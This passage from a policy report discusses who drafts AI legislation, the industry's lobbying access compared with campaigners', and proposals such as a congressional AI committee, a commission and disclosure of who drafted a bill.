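Industry drafts include Workday's model bill and Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic published its proposal while the main state bills were under debate and recommended it to legislators. The proposal would apply only to the largest developers, and it was the only one of the nine texts CSIS compared that had no security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. The state laws resemble it in other ways, but CSIS thinks companies, campaigners and governments influenced one another.

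Companies also have far more access to governments than campaigners do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, while all the non-industry groups together had 28. The comparison somewhat overstates the industry's advantage, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and ministers are supposed to meet businesses. In the United States, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

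### Who should write the law?

Critics object that voters did not choose these groups and cannot remove them. A few donors can also influence several laws at once. CSIS notes that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the EU's code and American state bills, and that some shared philanthropic funders.

Campaigners can reply that companies would keep writing drafts if campaigners stopped, which is a strong argument because companies have more money and access. They can also reply that their drafts have no force until elected legislators adopt them. That argument depends on whether legislators can judge the drafts, and the research on ALEC suggests that the legislators who most need a ready-made bill have the least time to check it.

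Several proposals would increase Congress's own capacity. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) proposes rebuilding the in-house technology think tank that Congress lost in 1995. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* calls for a committee on the danger of automated AI research, with members from both chambers. Such a committee could bring together work that Congress usually divides among many committees, and elected members would control the text. But they might still fail to agree on a bill. In 2011, Congress created a joint committee to reduce the deficit and promised a quick vote on any bill it produced, but the committee never produced a bill.

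In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) prefers a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government, and cites the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. That commission took about 20 months to report, which would be too slow for anyone who expects AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. An AI commission would also leave much of the thinking to unelected people, though Congress would have appointed them openly.

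Disclosing who drafted a bill is easier than creating a new institution. ControlAI published its draft, whereas the public learned of Workday's because journalists obtained a copy. California's bill analyses already name a bill's outside sponsors. Congress could go further by, for example, requiring a member who introduces a bill to name any organisation that supplied part of its text. This would let other members know whose work they were voting on, though it would not reveal informal advice.
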